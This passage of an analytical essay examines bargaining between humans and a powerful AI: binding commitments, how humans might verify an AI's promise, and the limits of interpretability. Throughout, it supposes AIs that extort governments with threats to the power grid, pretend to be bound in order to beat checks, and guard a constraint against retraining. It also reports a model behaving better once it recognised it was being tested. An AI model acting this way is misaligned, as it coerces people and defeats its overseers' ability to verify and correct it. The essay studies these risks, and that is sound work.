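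Once both programs are known, the AIs exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. Otherwise, each follows its stated fallback, which may be conflict.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in incompatible demands before either finds out. Promising to back down if the demands clash may not help, because the other side could exploit that promise by demanding more. For a similar reason, an AI in DiGiovanni's model that isn't yet ready to make the commitment it wants might close its channels to avoid seeing what the other side has done, so that the other side gains nothing by committing early to a high demand. Both sides might do this.

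In the grid case, a parliament might pass an unbreakable law against conceding more than 0.30 just as the AI rewrites itself to accept no less than 0.40. Both sides would prefer any division between 0.24 and 0.44 to a fight, but their commitments are incompatible, so they fight. This war happens because both sides can commit, whereas in Fearon's theory war can happen because a side is unable to.

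The Center hopes to reduce the damage through *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave them all better off whatever their original strategies were. The two sides might keep their demands but agree to settle any clash by a draw like Powell's instead of a fight. If both sides could bind themselves, neither would have to worry that the loser might reject the result. But each side may be tempted to demand more when disagreement is less harmful. The Center therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands.

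DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information, reputation and the choices of the AIs' developers. It also treats every commitment as fully credible, but the main thing humans would need to establish about an extortionist is whether its commitments are credible.

### What humans would have to verify

An AI that claims to have bound itself might show humans its code or weights and point to the constraint. Humans would then have to check that the system they were shown is the one running. This is fairly easy on machines they control, where they can compare the running file with the one they inspected, but much harder on machines the AI controls. Hammond and colleagues note that whoever deploys an agent may claim to be running one kind while using another. They suggest cryptographic methods, including some that could prove which model produced a given output, but such a proof would not rule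 out a different model running elsewhere.

Humans would also have to know that every other copy of the AI is bound. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a loophole for threats, in which an AI facing deactivation argues that a later version of itself will carry them out. The same loophole weakens promises, because one version could keep its word while another attacked. Identical copies pose little problem if humans can inspect one of them, but separately trained copies need separate checks. If each of 100 such copies has an independent 99 percent chance of being bound, the chance that all of them are bound is 37 percent.

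The constraint must then survive retraining and self-improvement. Fairly simple training greatly reduced misconduct in the Claude models that Kutasov and colleagues studied, so other training might remove a constraint just as easily. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares an AI that has become far more intelligent to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at the age of four. The comparison is loose, because an AI might carefully shape its successor, while a four-year-old can't design the adult they become. But even a sincere AI could be wrong about what its successor will do. If it protects the constraint against all retraining, humans can't correct a mistake in the constraint.

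A mistake in the terms of the commitment is likely, because restraint is hard to define. An AI bound never to attack the grid could sabotage the gas pipelines that supply the power stations, or pay someone else to attack the grid. An AI bound to make no new demands could still raise the price of a service that hospitals depend on. A very broad definition doesn't work either, since an AI forbidden to leave any human worse off could hardly do anything. Courts settle such questions when people disagree about a contract, but a stronger AI could ignore a court.

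In the earlier example, where a concession raises the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, humans should concede if they are more than 55 percent sure of the AI's restraint. If they are 90 percent sure of each of the four points, and the doubts are independent, they are 66 percent sure overall, which is enough. If they are 85 percent sure of each, they are only 52 percent sure overall and should refuse.

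This calculation treats the AI's honesty as fixed, but the AI can choose whether to bind itself, and its choice depends on how good the check is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with used cars. A working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so at a price of $8,000 the buyer needs to be at least 80 percent sure that the car works. If salesmen can tell that a buyer can't distinguish working cars from broken ones, they offer the broken ones.

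The same reasoning shows how reliable the check must be. Suppose a bound AI would get 0.34, which splits the bargaining surplus evenly. An AI that only pretends to be bound can take 0.68 after the concession if humans don't catch it, and gets 0.24 from an immediate fight if they do. The AI does better by really binding itself if the check catches more than 77 percent of pretenders. If humans offer only the minimum of 0.24, the AI gains nothing by binding itself even when the check is perfect, so humans would have to share some of the surplus. The check must also catch more than 77 percent of pretenders that have studied it and are trying to beat it.

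### Reading a promise off a model

Interpretability research is the most direct way to check whether a promise is really part of a model, but two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), saying it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

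Part of the reason is urgency. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers don't understand the limits of many monitoring techniques well, and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

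Researchers have made more progress in translating a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a pattern of internal activity in text, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method also helped automated auditors work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

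The training rewards descriptions that make the pattern easy to rebuild, but does not directly reward faithfulness. In practice, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitors, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Other tools are improving too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a better way to read which concepts a model is using partway through a calculation.

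Tools that examine or alter a model's internals can help show when good behaviour in tests is misleading. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, mainly because it had become much better at recognising them. When researchers suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8 percent. An AI might similarly make a promise and keep it in every trial because it knows that humans are watching.

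The outlook may be better than these changes of direction suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of the units examined had one main function and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

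Even if humans know what all but a few percent of a network's units respond to, verifying an AI's promise requires much more. They would have to know what the whole system will do in a situation that has never arisen, when it is stronger and has something to gain by cheating. The unexplained units could also be enough to hide an exception to the promise. Current tools might catch an AI that is already planning to break its promise, but they can't show that it will never form such a plan.

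### Being easy to predict

An AI may be able to read humans much better than they can read it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that this helps the humans. If a government has firmly decided never to pay and the AI can see this, the AI gains nothing by making a threat. But humans can't tell whether an AI has really decided to attack unless it is paid. The side that is easier to predict can therefore commit first and leave the other to adjust.

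*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the same imbalance as a disaster for humans, because they can't tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that won't. The two arguments are compatible because deterring a threat depends on the AI understanding humans' intentions, while trading concessions for a promise depends on humans understanding the AI's. The imbalance therefore makes it easier for humans to refuse a demand for a data centre, but more dangerous to grant it, since they can't tell whether the AI will honour the deal.

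Being readable helps humans only if they really have decided to refuse. The G8 countries agreed not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, only the United States and Britain have kept to the agreement. If an AI could foresee that a cabinet would give in after two days of blackout, it would be encouraged to cause one. It would also know how much to demand. In the one-round example, humans will concede up to 0.44. An AI that can see this limit can demand almost all of it, while one that has to guess might ask for less to avoid a fight.

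If the AI and the humans could read each other perfectly, it isn't clear who would win. The AI might give up because it sees that the humans will refuse, or the humans might concede because they see that the AI has bound itself to attack if they refuse.

### Threats become credible too

The noon program makes both a promise and a threat, and whatever makes one believable also makes the other believable. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use" for this reason. Even a credible promise can help an extortionist. Hammond and colleagues also note that ransomware victims have more reason to pay if the attacker can guarantee to restore their data.

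In the one-round model, an AI that already holds 0.30 is satisfied, so its threat to attack is not credible. If it could bind itself to attack unless it received just under 0.44, humans would do better to concede, and would lose up to 0.14 as a result. Humans benefit from the AI's ability to bind itself when it is dissatisfied and the concession it demands would make it much stronger. In that case, they fight and get 0.56 if the AI can't make a binding promise, but could keep as much as 0.76 if it can. A government helping an AI gain this ability should therefore consider which situation it is likely to face.

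Automatic commitments also make errors harder to correct. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues use it to illustrate the general problem that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. Letting people intervene doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system. In the grid case, the noon program could cut the power to a country that had paid if the transfer was recorded a few minutes late.

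Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting where AIs may make commitments and designing systems that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Humans might also be able to help an AI commit to promises without helping it commit to threats, because a promise of restraint forbids an action while a threat requires one. Developers could agree to install and certify only constraints that forbid actions, and refuse to host programs that would carry out an attack automatically. But they could not stop an AI from building such a program on machines it controlled.

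### What a binding promise would change

Powell's condition for war assumes that the AI cannot credibly promise humans a larger share than they could secure once it is stronger. If it could bind itself permanently to a share of 0.34, humans would keep 0.66 whether its chance of winning a war rose to 0.6 or 0.9, and no jump in its power would be large enough to rule out a deal. In Fearon's model of small concessions, a binding promise to stop would remove the fear that each concession will lead to another.

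The AI would have to bind itself not to make new demands, as well as not to attack. If it could never start a fight, it would find it harder to back a new demand with a threat, but it could still use salami tactics, taking a little at a time so that no single step seems worth fighting over.

A binding promise from the AI alone would not solve the first-strike problem. If the AI in the earlier off-switch example bound itself not to attack first, humans would gain even more from using the switch, and the AI's one-in-ten chance of winning would barely offset its losses. So it would want humans to bind themselves too, but a government that faces elections can't easily do that.

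The checks are easiest where humans have given up the least. If the AI runs only on machines that humans control, they can confirm which system is running, track its copies and prevent retraining. Most of the remaining doubt is then about the wording of the promise and what the model will do. Once humans release the weights, they can't be sure of any of this. If they grant the AI the right to improve itself, the system they inspected will soon be out of date. An AI could make the same promise in return for hosted compute or a copy of its weights, but handing over the weights would remove most of humans' ability to verify it.
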